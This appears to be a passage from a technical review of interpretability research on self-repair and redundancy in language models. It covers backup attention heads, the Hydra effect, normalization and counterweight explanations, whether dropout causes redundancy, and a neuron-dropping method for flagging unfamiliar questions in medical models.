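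The researchers disabled all three by replacing their outputs with averages from similar sentences about unrelated people. The model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had taken over, and they named the eight most influential ones backup name movers. Four of these closely resembled the original name movers. The other four behaved differently in the intact model, and one of them seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

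Deleting one head at a time would mostly miss the backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the model's other 141 heads by how much damage each deletion did. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen non-backup head with probability 0.60, not much better than chance. When the paper ranked heads by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed, the probability rose to 0.94.

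Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout had caused the backups by training the model to work with parts missing. This is plausible, but a rough calculation suggests that the effect would be weak. Dropout on a block's output removes scattered coordinates, never a whole head. In common implementations, dropout also sets individual attention weights to zero. At a rate of 10%, a name mover would lose its link to "Mary" in a tenth of training examples, but all three would lose it together in only one in a thousand. Dropout would therefore encourage the model to develop more than one name mover, but would do little to encourage eight backups.

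### Self-repair without dropout

The hypothesis also predicts that models trained without dropout have much less of this redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found plenty of it in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without any form of dropout. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport an athlete plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer with that layer's output on a different prompt.

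The study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's output raises the score of the predicted word. The total effect is how much that score falls when the layer is replaced and all later layers can respond. The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, though it should be at least as large. In one example, a later attention layer contributed more after the replacement, and late MLP layers that normally lower the predicted word's score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score.

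This experiment shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, so finding backup heads in GPT-2 is not evidence that dropout created them. McGrath and colleagues say it disproves the dropout hypothesis, but dropout could still make self-repair stronger or more common. The experiment can't rule that out because it used a different model and task and replaced whole layers, not single heads.

It is unclear what else could cause self-repair. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks parts of the network, which would act as a natural form of dropout, but they did not test this.

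### Does self-repair mean redundancy?

Some self-repair happens without spare copies. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair for individual attention heads in several models, including GPT-2 and Pythia, on ordinary text. It was common in later layers but incomplete, and it varied greatly from one word to the next. They estimate that the final normalization step may account for about 30% of the self-repair.

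Normalization can do this because it divides the residual stream by its overall size. A head that supports the predicted word often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The final normalization then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. If $S$ is the size before the head is removed and $S'$ the size afterwards, the word's score changes by approximately

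$$\Delta = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\times \text{original score} \;-\; \frac{S}{S'}\times \text{direct effect of the head}$$

Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The score then falls by only 0.21, so more than half of the head's contribution appears to have been repaired, although no other component has changed its output.

Ahmad and colleagues propose another explanation that doesn't require spare copies. They argue that many apparent backups are components that already counteract another component in the intact model. For example, suppose one head adds 3 to the score of "Mary" and a later head subtracts 40% of whatever the first one adds, so together they add 1.8. Deleting the first head then lowers the score by 1.8 instead of 3, because the later head has nothing to subtract.

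To test this, they varied the strength of a signal gradually instead of deleting it. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the models' effect on the verdict. They varied these neurons' activations and measured how 81 later components responded. Of these, 52 were counterweights whose contributions changed roughly linearly with the signal, as expected from a fixed opposition. If a component were a backup that switched on only after a failure, its contribution would have stayed flat and then jumped. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the task with Mary and John also responded roughly linearly, and all seven were counterweights.

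Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated. The difference may come from the method, since deleting a signal shrinks the residual stream, while replacing it with its opposite does not necessarily do so. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides self-repair in Llama 3.1 8B into three parts: later heads that stop suppressing the predicted word, a net backup response, and the final normalization. The level of self-repair is therefore a poor measure of how redundant a model is.

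It is an even weaker measure of polysemanticity, because a head that takes over from another head in a different layer does not make any MLP neuron respond to more features. Dropout could conceivably encourage redundancy between layers while reducing the number of features stored in each.

### Why GPT-2 and Pythia are not a matched pair

GPT-2 was trained with dropout, and the publicly released Pythia models were not. Comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of dropout, because they also differ in several other ways that could affect self-repair or the features they learn.

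| | GPT-2 | Pythia | Why it could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 10% | None | The effect under study |
| Word vectors for input and output | Shared | Separate | Shared vectors may make it easier for a head to recognize and suppress a predicted word |
| Attention and MLP in each layer | One after the other | In parallel | In GPT-2, an MLP can respond to a missing head in its own layer |
| Training text | WebText | The Pile | Different text may require different features |

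*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes attention heads that lower the score of a word the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. These heads contribute to self-repair because they suppress the word less when the model no longer predicts it. Pythia has such heads too, but the effect is weaker, which could be due to its lack of dropout, its separate input and output word vectors, or something else.

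The same problem affects a more surprising difference between models. In five of the seven model families that Patrawala and colleagues studied, each layer partly cancels what the previous layer wrote to the residual stream. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, and the researchers suggest that dropout may be the reason, because both designs include it.

This would fit the original purpose of dropout. A layer that relies on the next one to remove its errors is co-adapted with it, and dropout should make that arrangement less reliable. But the researchers did not test this explanation, and including dropout in a model's design has no effect if its rate is zero. The model families also differ in their training data and other design choices. Measuring the cancellation in the matched Pythia models would be a much better test.

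None of these studies counts monosemantic neurons in language models that differ only in dropout, so the low share of GPT-2 neurons with good explanations can't be attributed to dropout. The experiments with SoLU and with sparse weights don't isolate dropout's effect either, because they changed other parts of training.

### Removing neurons to detect unfamiliar questions

Among language-model studies, *Polysemantic Dropout* links dropout and polysemanticity most explicitly, but it uses dropout only after training. It flags a question as unfamiliar if dropping a few neurons changes the model's answer. The medical models that Gupta and colleagues tested, EYE-LLaMA for eye care and MentaLLaMA for mental health, are based on LLaMA 2.

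For each question, they switched off the most active neurons in a layer, rather than random ones, five at a time until another language model judged that the answer had changed or 30 neurons were off. They then compared the number switched off with the numbers for questions known to be within the specialty, and combined the results from three layers.

The full method ranked a random unfamiliar question as more unusual than a random familiar one with a probability of 0.83 to 0.96, depending on the model and the questions. With only the number of neurons removed, the probability fell to between 0.48 and 0.58 for EYE-LLaMA, which is close to guessing, and between 0.69 and 0.73 for MentaLLaMA.

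Comparing that number with those for familiar questions raised the probability considerably, even in a single layer. This is odd because the comparison should not change the order of the questions. The improvement may come from how the method treats questions whose answers never changed. Either way, the raw results are weak evidence that EYE-LLaMA has more redundancy for questions about eyes.

The method may also have partly detected the questions' format instead of their subject. Multiple-choice answers changed more easily than free-text answers, and one of the two sets of unfamiliar questions was entirely multiple-choice.

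Gupta and colleagues take the link between redundancy and polysemantic neurons from Marshall and Kirchner but do not test it. Testing it would require measuring how many features the removed neurons respond to, and checking whether answers that depend on more polysemantic neurons survive the removal of more of those neurons.
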